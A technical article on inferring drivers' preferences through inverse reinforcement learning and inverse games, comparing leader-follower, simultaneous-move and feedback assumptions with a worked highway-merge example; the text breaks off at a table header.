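# Leader-follower and simultaneous-move assumptions in inferring drivers' preferences, and the errors a wrong assumption causes

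## Inferring what drivers want when two cars affect each other

Researchers in robotics and traffic engineering use recordings of how cars moved to infer drivers' preferences, meaning how much each driver cares about getting ahead, driving smoothly and keeping a safe distance. On an empty road the inference is fairly direct. When a second car is nearby, it also depends on an assumption about how each driver took the other into account, and a wrong assumption can lead researchers to infer the wrong preferences.

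Suppose a car on a highway on-ramp speeds up a little, a car on the main road brakes hard, and the first car merges ahead of the second. If the drivers chose at the same time, neither expecting to influence the other, their behavior suggests that the merging driver cared little about a tight gap and the main-road driver cared a lot. But the merging driver may have been pushy and counted on the other to brake, in which case speeding up only a little made sense even for someone who wanted plenty of room. In a simple model where each driver trades off the effort of changing speed against the discomfort of a tight gap, two drivers who care equally about the gap can produce these same paths if the merging driver chooses first and knows how the other will react.

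### From motion to weights

An analyst usually writes down what a driver wants as a cost function: a number that the driver, by assumption, tries to keep as low as possible. In its common form it is a weighted sum. For the merge it could look like this:

$$\text{cost} = w_{\text{effort}} \times \text{effort} \;+\; w_{\text{progress}} \times \text{lost progress} \;+\; w_{\text{gap}} \times \text{closeness}$$

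Effort might be measured as squared acceleration, lost progress as the shortfall from the driver's preferred speed, and closeness as a penalty that grows as the gap shrinks below a comfortable one. Each weight $w$ sets how much its item counts, and the weights are the preferences that the analyst wants to infer. Many papers instead write a reward that the driver maximises, which is the cost with its sign flipped.

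Working models have more items. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses five: two for safety, two for getting closer to the destination and one for comfort. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives every vehicle ten numbers of its own: eight weights, a desired speed and a delay in perceiving other cars. In models like these, the analyst picks the items by hand and estimates only the numbers from data.

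Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the standard way of getting the weights. It looks for a cost function that would make the driver's recorded motion roughly the best, which reverses ordinary planning, where the cost function is given and the best motion has to be found. The analyst tries a set of weights, works out how a driver with those weights would have moved in the recorded situation, and adjusts the weights until the result matches what the driver did as closely as possible. Nobody drives perfectly, so the method needs some tolerance for error. In the maximum-entropy version, which *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes, lower-cost behaviour is exponentially more probable, but higher-cost behaviour remains possible. A slightly clumsy merge then counts as weak evidence about the driver's weights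 and does not contradict the whole model. The resulting weights can be quite specific to a person. For one overtaking driver, *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports weights that put speed above ride comfort.

This inference can recover only the relative sizes of the weights. Multiplying every weight by ten makes every manoeuvre cost ten times as much, but the same manoeuvre still has the lowest cost, so the driver does the same thing. *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations* (Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2023) fixes the scale in its worked example by requiring the weights to add up to one. The example also keeps every weight above zero, because a driver whose weights were all zero would be indifferent between all manoeuvres, and those weights would fit any recording.

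Allowing for noisy driving does not recover the scale of the rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a demonstrator who is more or less random than the analyst assumed looks just like one with rescaled rewards. A driver with strong preferences who drives sloppily can therefore look the same as a precise driver with weak ones. The analyst can hope to learn only how a driver trades one preference against another, such as how much extra braking the driver will accept for another metre of gap.

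A weight is identifiable if the data can determine its value, which requires that different values would have produced different observations. The overall scale of the weights never meets this requirement, and individual weights can fail it too. Khakpour and colleagues found that their recordings did not identify two of the eight weights, those on avoiding crossing traffic and on steering effort. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this ambiguity as basic to the problem, because people can have different reasons for doing the same thing, so behaviour alone is often consistent with more than one reward.

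So far we have explained only one driver's behaviour. In the merge, the braking on the main road made sense given what the merging car did, and the merging car's path may have made sense only given the braking. Khakpour and colleagues observe that existing IRL driver models represent other vehicles either as fixed predictions or through a utility that the drivers share, so no driver's plan depends on how a self-interested neighbour will respond. To drop that restriction, an analyst has to solve an inverse game, which means finding a cost function for each driver such that the drivers' joint behaviour matches the joint recording. Peters and colleagues do this for simulated highway traffic. One driver wants to hold a steady speed and must change lanes to pass slower cars, which would force a faster driver to slow down, so neither driver's motion can be explained without the other's aims.

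### What each driver assumes about the other

Predicting what two drivers will do requires both their cost functions and an interaction assumption, which is a rule for how they take each other into account. The controller in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), for instance, has one set of costs for speed, effort and collision risk, and its designers can run it under either of two such rules. An analyst inferring costs from observed driving also has to choose a rule, usually before looking at any weights.

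All the candidates rely on a best response, the choice that minimises a driver's own cost given what the other driver does. If the merging car will reach a certain point at a certain speed, the best response of the driver behind is the amount of braking that best balances effort, delay and closeness according to that driver's preferences.

Under the fixed-trajectory assumption, the driver responds to the other car's path but has no effect on it. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, assumes that people who meet an automated car take its plan as fixed and do the best they can around it, without trying to influence it. This avoids solving the full game between the two, which is intractable and tends to have many solutions, with no way to tell which one the person has in mind. People also do not seem to make everyday decisions by solving such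 a game. Engineers have traditionally made the same assumption about human-driven cars, designing automated cars to predict where a human-driven car will go and then keep out of its way. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, describe the resulting driving as safe but defensive and hard to interpret.

Under the simultaneous-move assumption, also called the Nash assumption after the mathematician John Nash, neither driver moves first, and each driver's choice is a best response to the other's. The merging driver speeds up by the best amount given how hard the driver on the main road brakes, and the driver on the main road brakes by the best amount given how much the merging driver speeds up. Neither would gain by changing only their own choice. Each driver correctly expects what the other will do and treats it as fixed, so neither reasons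 that "if I push in harder, they will brake harder".

Under the leader-follower assumption, also called the Stackelberg assumption after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, the leader chooses first, anticipating the follower's best response to each option, and the follower then responds. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* gives the everyday example of a car nudging into the next lane so that the cars there slow down. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) compared two planners for an automated car changing lanes. The car merged behind the human driver when its planner treated that driver as a moving obstacle, and ahead when its planner anticipated the driver's braking.

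The follower in such a pair responds to the leader's path and cannot influence it, just as the fixed-trajectory assumption describes. So in the opening merge example, the leader-follower and simultaneous-move assumptions disagree only about the merging driver. Whether that driver led or both drivers chose at the same time, the driver on the main road was making a best response to the same path.

A separate modeling choice is what counts as a plan. In open-loop play, each driver commits at the start to a whole sequence of controls, such as four seconds of gentle acceleration and then a lane change. Peters and colleagues suggest that this suits situations where something blocks the view, so no new information will arrive, or where people don't think that far ahead. In feedback play, each driver follows a rule that reacts to the current situation at every moment ("ease off if that car hasn't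 started braking by the end of the ramp") and plans knowing that the other driver does too.

Two drivers in feedback play can choose simultaneously and still influence each other, because one driver's early action changes the situation to which the other applies their rule a second later. A driver who makes an open-loop plan, follows it briefly and then makes a new one will also look responsive to an observer, but never counts on the other driver's reaction when choosing. Both open-loop and feedback plans are compatible with simultaneous moves or with a leader and a follower.

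None of these assumptions requires drivers to do game theory in their heads. Khakpour and colleagues use a feedback version of the simultaneous-move assumption to compute how conflicts resolve, and they say explicitly that they are not making a claim about what drivers calculate.

### Three meanings of "leading"

In traffic engineering, "leader" usually means the car in front. In the model of Khakpour and colleagues, the leader is defined only by its position, as the nearest car ahead in the same stream of traffic.

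"Leading" can also mean moving first in time. Recordings show which car changed its speed first, but a later change by the other car is not necessarily a response. In *Choose Your Game Wisely*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) looked for responses in six sets of recorded traffic and found a measurable one in only about 41% of the pairs they could assess. They add that timing alone does not establish how drivers decide.

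In the game-theoretic sense, the leader is the driver who takes the other's response into account when choosing, who need not be the driver who visibly acts first. *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving* (2021) even describes the Stackelberg game as simultaneous, with the follower responding to the choice it expects the leader to make.

A driver can be in front and move first in a merge and still be the follower. Suppose the car on the main road is slightly ahead of the car on the ramp. The main-road driver expects the ramp car to push in and starts braking before it has sped up at all. The main-road driver is the follower because the braking was a response to the expected merge, and the ramp driver was counting on that response.

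Some papers use "leader" in yet another sense. Liu and colleagues call a driver who intends to go first a leader and one who intends to yield a follower, regardless of their positions on the road. Their follower picks the path with the least bad worst case over everything the other car might do. This is more cautious than a best response, and it does not depend on which path the leader has picked. Finding leaders with such a model is therefore not quite the same as finding Stackelberg leaders. From here on, "leader" has the game-theoretic meaning.

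### What the weights are for

IRL has had two purposes since Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in a 2000 paper, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). One is to model how people and animals behave, and the other is to give an artificial agent a reward function with which it can do a task well. In driving, these have become three uses.

One use of inferred preferences is to predict what a driver will do. An automated car that knows roughly how the driver beside it weighs delay against closeness to other cars can predict whether that driver will make room. Dragan describes a planner that did this with a human reward function learned beforehand through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The planner sometimes merged in front of people because they could slow down.

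Another application is traffic simulation, where engineers want artificial drivers to negotiate intersections as real ones do, including in situations that nobody has recorded. Khakpour and colleagues fitted their model to 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C., and then simulated conflicts tighter than any in the data. The cars collided in 43% of these simulations. The two weights that could not be identified from the recordings governed collisions and comfort in turns. The researchers set these weights from safety and comfort targets instead and made the model's penalty for contact stiffer, after which the collisions disappeared. A model can reproduce ordinary traffic well even when the data provide little information about the weights that matter most in an emergency.

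The last use is to adopt the inferred weights as an automated car's own goals, so that it pursues what people want. Dragan argues that people are terrible at writing down what they want, so a robot should estimate its objective from human behaviour. Mistakes in the weights also matter most in this use. Skalse and Abate note that false preferences are acceptable to someone who only wants to imitate a demonstrator, as long as they help the imitation, but not to someone who wants to know the demonstrator's actual preferences.

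Suppose the merging driver in the opening example was careful but counted on the other driver to brake, and an analyst who assumed simultaneous moves inferred that the merging driver cared little about gaps. The wrong weights may still predict the next merge on that ramp tolerably well. But if an automated car uses them when it comes up behind a slow lorry, whose driver has no reason to react to it, the car will follow too closely. The merging driver would have stayed further back, knowing that the lorry driver would not open the gap.

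A wrong interaction assumption is a form of misspecification, a mismatch between the model that the analyst assumed and the process that produced the behaviour. Other parts of the model can also be wrong. The cost function may lack an item that drivers care about, or the model may ignore the time that people take to notice each other. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever remove misspecification entirely, except perhaps in very narrow domains. For them, the practical issue is how sensitive the inferred preferences are to errors in the model. The problem may be manageable if a mostly accurate model of behaviour gives mostly accurate preferences, but it may not be if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the preferences.

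## What each assumption lets the analyst solve for

Each interaction assumption gives an equation linking a driver's weights to the recorded motion. The analyst puts the recording into the equation and solves for the weights, so different assumptions can give different weights from the same recording.

Take the merge again, with driver 1 on the ramp and driver 2 on the main road. Let $u_1$ be how much driver 1 speeds up and $u_2$ how much driver 2 brakes. To keep the equations short, suppose each driver cares only about effort and closeness:

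$$J_1(u_1,u_2)=a_1E(u_1)+b_1C(u_1,u_2), \qquad J_2(u_1,u_2)=a_2E(u_2)+b_2C(u_1,u_2)$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the two drivers' costs, $a$ is a driver's weight on effort, and $b$ is the weight on keeping a gap. Effort $E$ grows with the size of the speed change. Closeness $C$ falls when driver 1 speeds up more or driver 2 brakes more, because both open the gap. $E$ and $C$ can be nonlinear, but the costs are linear in the weights because each weight multiplies its term. In a real recording, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are sequences of accelerations and steering movements, and an equation like the ones below holds for every entry.

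At a driver's best choice, a slight change in either direction leaves the cost almost unchanged, so the derivative of the cost is zero. This first-order condition also holds at a choice that is better only than similar choices, so the analyst need not assume that the driver weighed every alternative, such as waiting for the next gap.

### Holding the other car's path fixed

Under the fixed-trajectory assumption, driver 1 treats the other car's path as a constant, $\bar u_2$. The condition is

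$$a_1E'(u_1)+b_1\frac{\partial C}{\partial u_1}(u_1,\bar u_2)=0$$

The first term is the extra effort of speeding up slightly more, which is positive. The second is the change in closeness that results, which is negative because the gap widens. Driver 1 speeds up until a little more effort costs exactly as much as the extra room is worth. Rearranging gives the ratio of the weights:

$$\frac{b_1}{a_1}=\frac{E'(u_1)}{-\,\dfrac{\partial C}{\partial u_1}(u_1,\bar u_2)}$$

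The analyst can calculate everything on the right-hand side of the equation, and one equation determines one ratio. A cost function with more terms needs more equations, which come from other points in the recording or from other recordings of the same driver.

The result depends on which path for car 2 the analyst holds constant. The analyst can use the path car 2 actually took, including the braking, which assumes that driver 1 foresaw the braking perfectly. The alternative is a forecast in which car 2 keeps its initial speed, which assumes that driver 1 did not foresee the braking at all. The gap between the cars is smaller in the forecast. If discomfort rises more and more steeply as the gap shrinks, a little extra speed would have relieved much more of it in the forecast than on the recorded path. Driver 1 added only a little speed, so the analyst who uses the forecast infers a weaker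 dislike of closeness.

Both versions are in use. The IRL model that Khakpour and colleagues run for comparison extrapolates the other cars' motion at constant velocity from their starting positions, over windows of around eight seconds. A variant of their own model instead assumes that each of the other cars heads for its destination at its preferred speed and ignores everyone else. Saying only that a study "took the other car's path as given" therefore omits which path it used, and that choice affects the weights.

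### Both drivers choosing at once

In an open-loop simultaneous-move game, both drivers' conditions hold together:

$$a_1E'(u_1)+b_1\frac{\partial C}{\partial u_1}(u_1,u_2)=0, \qquad a_2E'(u_2)+b_2\frac{\partial C}{\partial u_2}(u_1,u_2)=0$$

Predicting the merge requires solving the two equations together, because $u_2$ appears in driver 1's equation and $u_1$ in driver 2's. Inferring the weights is easier because the recording supplies $u_1$ and $u_2$. The only unknowns left are $a_1$ and $b_1$ in driver 1's equation and $a_2$ and $b_2$ in driver 2's, so the equations share no unknowns. Each equation is also the fixed-trajectory condition, with the other car's recorded path as the constant. With noiseless data and no shared constraint, inferring weights under the open-loop Nash assumption is therefore the same as running fixed-trajectory IRL on each driver separately.

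Peters and colleagues derive this for whole trajectories. Each driver's condition becomes a set of equations for each time step, with extra unknowns called costates. A costate measures how much a small shift in the cars' positions and speeds at one moment would add to that driver's later costs. When the recording is exact and the costs are linear in the weights, the equations are linear in the weights and costates together. They also separate completely by driver, so a computer can solve the drivers' parts in parallel.

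With perfect data, an inverse open-loop game recovers the same weights as single-driver IRL if the single-driver version used the other driver's recorded path. The two methods differ in prediction, because only the game lets a change in one driver's weights alter both drivers' paths.

If the recording contains errors, or lacks speeds and accelerations, the two drivers' equations are no longer separate problems, because the true $u_2$ is an unknown that appears in both. Peters and colleagues estimate both paths and both sets of weights together, and require the estimated paths to satisfy both conditions. Assuming that driver 2 chose sensibly then helps to correct the measured position of car 2, and the corrected position goes into driver 1's equation. The simpler procedure doesn't use this information, because it smooths the recording without regard to the game and then fits each driver alone.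 Joint estimation is harder to compute, because unknown weights multiply unknown positions and a search can settle on a poor solution. It also relies more heavily on the interaction assumption. If the drivers were not choosing simultaneously, requiring both conditions to hold biases the estimated paths towards motion that didn't happen.

A shared collision constraint, which forbids the gap from falling below a minimum instead of only penalizing a small gap, also changes the equations. When the cars pass right at the limit, each driver's condition gains a term with an unknown multiplier that measures how strongly the constraint affects that driver. Driver 1's extra speed could then reflect a preference for a larger gap or the need to satisfy the constraint, and the analyst cannot separate the two from a single recording at the limit. If the analyst also assumes that the multiplier is the same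 for both drivers, as one common version of the equilibrium does, the two drivers' equations share an unknown and need to be solved together. *Using Inverse Optimization to Learn Cost Functions in Generalized Nash Games* (2021) works with optimality conditions for games with joint constraints of this kind. Khakpour and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assigning a large penalty to contact between cars, which leaves the form of the conditions unchanged.

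### The leader's extra term

Now let driver 1 lead. Driver 2 still makes a best response to driver 1's path, so the follower's condition is the same as before. Write $r(u_1)$ for the braking that this condition implies for each possible $u_1$. The leader minimises $J_1(u_1,r(u_1))$, in which $u_1$ appears twice, and the chain rule gives

$$\underbrace{a_1E'(u_1)+b_1\frac{\partial C}{\partial u_1}}_{\text{own effect}}\;+\;\underbrace{r'(u_1)\;b_1\frac{\partial C}{\partial u_2}}_{\text{influence term}}=0$$

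The influence term is the follower's response slope times the derivative of the leader's cost with respect to the follower's move. The slope $r'(u_1)$ is how much more driver 2 brakes for each extra unit of speed from driver 1. Differentiating the follower's own condition gives its value:

$$r'(u_1)=-\,\frac{\partial^2J_2/\partial u_1\partial u_2}{\partial^2J_2/\partial u_2^2}$$

In this merge the slope is negative because driver 2 brakes less when driver 1 speeds up more and makes more room. The other factor is also negative, since driver 1 feels less crowded when driver 2 brakes more. Their product is positive, so it acts as a penalty on speeding up. When the leader makes room, the follower eases off the brake and takes some of it back. A leader who understands this speeds up less and leaves the follower to brake more.

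An analyst who omits the response term concludes that the driver could have gained plenty of room with a little effort but chose not to, and so infers too small a gap weight. With the term included, the same effort gains less room, so the gap weight must be larger to explain the driver's choice. How much larger depends on the response slope, as the next section shows with numbers.

The slope depends on the weights of driver 2, the follower, so the analyst has to estimate those first, from driver 2's condition. The analyst then calculates the slope and solves for driver 1's weights, which again enter linearly. Errors in each step carry over to the next. The slope also depends on the second derivatives of driver 2's costs, which measure how sharply the costs curve, and two cost functions that fit driver 2's recorded braking equally well can have different second derivatives.

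If either factor is zero, the influence term vanishes and the leader's weights are the same as in the simultaneous game. Some models called leader-follower have no influence term, including the one Li, Yao and colleagues (2019) present in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*. They argue that a driver reacts with a delay and cannot see what the other is doing at that same instant. Their follower therefore prepares for the worst thing the leader might do, and the leader knows it. Because the follower's move does not depend on the leader's current choice, the slope is zero, and the leader makes a best response to a cautious plan it can predict.

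Many driving models offer only a few options, such as merging or waiting, so the analyst compares the payoffs of those options instead of differentiating. Suppose driver 1 merged and driver 2 gave way. Under simultaneous moves, merging must have been at least as good for driver 1 as waiting while driver 2 still gave way. If driver 1 leads and driver 2 follows, merging must have been at least as good for driver 1 as waiting and letting driver 2 pass, if that is how driver 2 would have responded. Each comparison gives a range of possible weights instead of one ratio. If the follower has several equally good replies, the leader in *A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging* (2020) judges an option by the reply that is worst for the leader, and chooses the safer option if a tie remains.

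### Rules that react to the situation

In feedback play each driver follows a rule and knows that the other has one too. Consider two moments, "now" and "later". Let $x$ be the positions and speeds of the cars after the first move, and $\pi_2(x)$ the rule that gives driver 2's later braking. Driver 1's condition for the first move is

$$\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial u_1^{\text{now}}}+\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial u_2^{\text{later}}}\,\frac{\partial \pi_2}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial u_1^{\text{now}}}=0$$

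The first term covers every effect of the move on driver 1's cost if driver 2's later braking stays the same. The second, an influence term, covers how the move changes the situation, which changes driver 2's braking and therefore driver 1's cost. Driver 1's own later adjustment adds nothing, because that later move is already the best one available, so small changes in it don't affect the cost. Driver 2 has a matching equation with its own influence term.

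Drivers who choose simultaneously influence each other, but only with a delay. At the last moment nobody has time to react, so the conditions reduce to those of the open-loop game. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (S K, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version for any number of steps. In the open-loop problem, each player's optimisation contains the others' controls as constants, while in the feedback problem it contains the others' future rules as constraints. The paper also covers cases in between, where one player can see the other but not the reverse, so only the visible player can count on a reaction.

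*Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (Li, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) gives a highway example. Car 1 wants to guide car 2 into a particular lane and does not care where it drives itself, while car 2 wants to line up with car 1 and hold a certain speed. In open-loop play, car 1 treats car 2's path as fixed, so nothing car 1 does can bring car 2 closer to the target lane, and its best plan is to spend no effort. In feedback play, car 1 has a reason to steer because car 2 will follow. An analyst who assumed open-loop play could not explain car 1's steering by its wish to guide car 2, because the term for that wish has a derivative of zero in car 1's optimality condition and drops out, whatever its weight.

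With the more realistic equation, the analyst can no longer solve for the drivers' weights one driver at a time. Driver 2's later rule depends on what driver 1 will do later, and therefore on both drivers' weights. The conditions are no longer linear in the weights, and there is no follower whose weights the analyst could find first.

A technical choice can also remove influence from a feedback model. When Khakpour and colleagues include a delay in how drivers perceive each other, their solver treats the other car's delayed position as given data and removes it from the driver's local model. The penalty for contact has no delay, so it is the only cost term left through which a driver could count on the other's reaction. They set the delay to zero for predictions on new recordings, which restores the influence.

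### Shared aims and noisy choices

Drivers who cooperate fully would minimise their total cost, $J_1+J_2$. Driver 1's condition then contains the effect of the move on driver 2's cost:

$$a_1E'(u_1)+(b_1+b_2)\frac{\partial C}{\partial u_1}=0$$

This extra term reflects courtesy, whereas the influence term reflects how the other driver's reaction affects the leader. Driver 2's condition contains the same sum, $b_1+b_2$. If both drivers experience closeness in the same way, as in this example, the analyst cannot tell from the recording whose dislike of it shaped the motion. An analyst who wrongly assumed self-interest would attribute both drivers' gap weights to driver 1. Khakpour and colleagues include a cooperative variant of this kind, with the same cost terms as their game, to isolate the effect of the coupling between drivers.

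All the conditions so far assume exact optimisation. Maximum-entropy IRL instead gives each choice $u_1$ a probability proportional to $e^{-J_1(u_1,\bar u_2)}$, so the choice that satisfies the first-order condition becomes the most likely one. The analyst still has to decide what to put in for $\bar u_2$.

A quantal response model extends this to two noisy drivers who take account of each other's noise. When both choose at once, driver 1's probabilities are

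$$P_1(u_1)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{u_2}P_2(u_2)\,J_1(u_1,u_2)\Big)$$

and driver 2's have the same form. Driver 1 averages over what driver 2 might do. The number $\lambda$ sets how reliably drivers pick the cheaper option, from pure chance at zero to perfect optimisation as it grows without limit. Changing the model to leader-follower means replacing $P_2(u_2)$ with $P_2(u_2\mid u_1)$, the probability of each reply to the leader's particular move, and the influence now works through those probabilities. Noise is thus a separate assumption, which an analyst can combine with any view of who takes whom into account.

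Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, uses the leader-follower form for drivers who cut into tight gaps on German motorways. The driver cutting in leads and estimates how likely the driver behind is to yield. But in three of Song's four models, cutting in is worth the same to the leader whether the other driver yields or not, so the probability of yielding cancels out of the leader's decision. In the simplest of these three, yielding and carrying on are also worth the same to the driver behind, so the model predicts that this driver yields half the time in every situation. The fitted weights in all three models therefore describe a driver choosing alone, given the traffic at that moment. Song also lets the weights absorb $\lambda$, so large weights may reflect either strong preferences or precise driving, an ambiguity found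 in any noisy-choice model.

### Two ways to fit the weights

No set of weights satisfies the conditions exactly on real data, so the analyst has to choose what to make small.

One method is to put the recorded motion into the optimality equations and choose the weights that minimise the sum of the squared deviations from zero. When the costs are linear in the weights, this problem is convex, so it has no false minima and a computer can solve it quickly. The analyst still has to fix the overall scale of the weights. The method also needs every position, speed and control, and recording errors enter the equations directly. Under the open-loop Nash assumption, the problem still separates into one per driver, even with noisy data, because the method never revises the recorded paths. It is hard to use for feedback games because the conditions at one time step contain the solutions for all later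 steps. Li, Chiu and colleagues expect numerical trouble in extending it to nonlinear feedback games.

The other route repeatedly solves the forward game. For each guess at the weights, the analyst computes both drivers' motion and compares it with the recording. Khakpour and colleagues do this one vehicle at a time, trying 28 settings for each vehicle in each of two rounds and re-solving the whole game for every trial. They compare positions at the same instants, so a car on the right path that arrives a second late is wrong by roughly the distance it covers in a second. This makes the fit sensitive to timing, and therefore to yielding. The route works with any interaction assumption that a computer can solve, and it can handle missing speeds. However, it is slow, and it can fail in a way that the violation method cannot. A merge often has two equilibria, one for each order of passing, and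 the solver's starting point determines which one it finds. If it finds the one with the wrong car first, the right weights can fit the recording poorly.

The joint estimation method by Peters and colleagues lies between the two. It requires an estimated trajectory to satisfy the optimality conditions exactly, so it allows for noise without solving the game again for every guess.

The two approaches also measure error in different units. A small violation of the optimality conditions means that a slight change of plan would have been only a little better for the driver, and this can hold even when the driver's path is many metres from the one the model predicts. A wrong interaction assumption therefore distorts the estimated weights differently under each approach.

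### What published models assume

Research on merging used to consider only how main-road traffic affects the merging car. In *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*, Kita (1999) argued that the two drivers should be analyzed jointly because main-road drivers often change lanes to make room. In Kita's *Game theoretical analysis of interaction between merging and through cars at on-ramps*, each driver forecasts the other's action and then does what is best for themselves, possibly choosing between actions at random with certain probabilities. Arbis and Dixit (2019) also assume mutual forecasting in lane changes, but add quantal response because drivers misperceive the traffic around them.

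Yoo and Langari (2020), in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes*, argue instead for a leader-follower model because the driver who wants to change lanes starts the chain of decisions. They object to Kita's model because the other driver may have considerations the first doesn't know about, and so may not act as the game predicts. This objection is fair, but it applies just as much to a leader who counts on a particular response.

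| Year | Model | Assumption | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Kita | Simultaneous moves | Merging and main-road drivers affect each other |
| 2016 | Sadigh and colleagues | Leader-follower; the automated car leads | Its actions change what people do, whether or not its planner allows for that |
| 2017 | Dragan | People take the automated car's path as fixed | The full game is intractable and has many solutions |
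| 2019 | Li, Yao and colleagues | Leader-follower with a worst-case follower | Right-of-way rules favour one driver; reactions take time |
| 2019 | Arbis and Dixit | Quantal response | Drivers make errors of perception |
| 2020 | Yoo and Langari | Leader-follower; the lane changer leads | The lane changer starts the chain of decisions |
| 2020 | Hang and colleagues | Simultaneous moves and leader-follower, compared | Cars as equals, or one car that plans around the rest |
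| 2023 | Peters and colleagues | Open-loop simultaneous moves | Blocked views or limited foresight; easier to compute |
| 2023 | Li, Chiu and colleagues | Feedback simultaneous moves | Captures more complex behaviour |
| 2026 | Song | Noisy leader-follower, mostly without influence | The driver cutting in anticipates a response; people make errors |
| 2026 | Khakpour and colleagues | Feedback simultaneous moves | Each plan should depend on self-interested responses |

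Some of these reasons concern how drivers affect, anticipate or misperceive each other, and others concern traffic rules or how much computation a model needs. They are sensible grounds for building a model, but they do not show what a particular driver was relying on. For example, a right-of-way rule sets who should go first, but a driver with priority may not be relying on anyone to react. Researchers also have not settled on one assumption for each type of manoeuvre. For merging from a ramp, *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Lin and Tian (2025), lists both leader-follower games and Bayesian games, in which drivers are unsure of each other's aims.

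Several of the models in the table never infer weights from interactions, because their designers set the cost functions by hand or learn them elsewhere. For example, a chapter in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) describes learning human drivers' weights from simulator data, by maximum-entropy IRL among other methods, and then planning for an automated car that influences those drivers. Single-driver IRL on recorded paths suits this approach if the recorded drivers were followers, because a follower takes the other car's trajectory as fixed. It would give the wrong weights for drivers who were influencing the other car.

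In *Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, Hang and colleagues (2020) ran leader-follower and simultaneous-move games in the same lane-change model and reported a decision cost over 20% lower with the automated car as leader. This isn't evidence about how people drive, because in theory leading never raises the leader's decision cost. The leader could always pick the move it would have made in the simultaneous game, and a follower with a single best reply would then respond as before.

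## A worked merge: how far each wrong assumption shifts the weights

A merge with invented numbers shows how large these errors can be. A merging car M and a through car T are $G=10$ metres short of the gap that both drivers want. M gains $a$ metres by speeding up and T drops back $b$ metres by braking, which leaves a shortfall of $e=G-a-b$. The drivers' costs are

$$J_M=a^2+m\,e^2,\qquad J_T=b^2+t\,e^2$$

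Effort has a weight of one in both drivers' cost functions, which fixes the scale, and $m$ and $t$ are the two drivers' gap weights. Their true values are $m=t=1$, so an analyst who infers that one driver cares more about the gap than the other has made a mistake.

### The same drivers in a different order

If both drivers choose at once, M treats $b$ as fixed and expects each extra metre of $a$ to remove a full metre of shortfall. Setting the derivative of $J_M$ to zero gives $2a-2me=0$, or $a=me$. Likewise, T's condition is $b=te$. If both weights are one, $a$, $b$ and $e$ are equal, and since they add up to 10, each is 3.33 metres.

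Now let M lead. T still makes a best response, so $b=te$ as before. Substituting $e=10-a-b$ and solving for the shortfall that T will leave gives

$$e=\frac{10-a}{1+t},\qquad b=\frac{t}{1+t}\,(10-a)$$

With $t=1$, T makes up half of whatever M leaves. M knows this and minimises

$$a^2+m\left(\frac{10-a}{1+t}\right)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $a=me/(1+t)$, which is $e/2$ when both weights are one. T's move $b$ equals $e$, so the three distances add up to $2.5e$. This total is 10, so $e=4$, $a=2$ and $b=4$.

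M gains less ground when it leads because, for every extra metre it gains, T drops back half a metre less, so the gap between them grows by only half a metre. Leading lowers M's cost from 22.2 to 20 and raises T's from 22.2 to 32. Together, the cars open 6 metres of the gap instead of 6.67.

Both drivers benefit from the gap, no matter who opens it, so the merge is like two people contributing money to something they share. Economic theory predicts that the two will contribute less in total when one goes first, and *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009) reports a two-person experiment that supports this prediction.

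There is also direct evidence that people whose cost functions stay fixed behave differently when they lead. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) had 20 people play a game in which a person and a machine each chose one number and each had a quadratic cost. Each person saw their cost as the height of a bar and tried to make it as small as possible, without seeing the machine's choices. The machine kept adjusting its number to lower its own cost, at one of seven speeds. At the slowest speed, people's choices were close to the simultaneous-move outcome. At the fastest, the machine was in effect best-responding to whatever the person did, and people moved to the outcome in which they led, which lowered their costs.

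An analyst who assumed simultaneous moves at every speed would have inferred a change in preferences that never happened. The participants did not need to know they were leading, because they could find the better choice by watching the bar. Drivers get only one attempt at a given merge, so they would need to have learned the better choice from earlier merges.

### Working back to the weights

The analyst infers the weights by solving the same conditions for $m$ and $t$. If the drivers move simultaneously, $m=a/e$ and $t=b/e$. If M leads, $t$ is still $b/e$, but $m=(1+t)\,a/e$.

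Suppose M led, so the recording shows 2, 4 and 4 metres. An analyst who assumes simultaneous moves infers $m=2/4=0.5$ and $t=4/4=1$, and concludes that the merging driver cares half as much about the gap as the through driver. If the drivers really moved simultaneously and the analyst assumes that M led, the analyst infers $m=2$ and $t=1$. A leading M could have moved less and left T to move more, so only a strong dislike of small gaps would explain M moving 3.33 metres.

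| How the drivers chose | $a$, $b$, $e$ in metres | What the analyst assumes | Inferred $m$ (true value 1) | Inferred $t$ (true value 1) |
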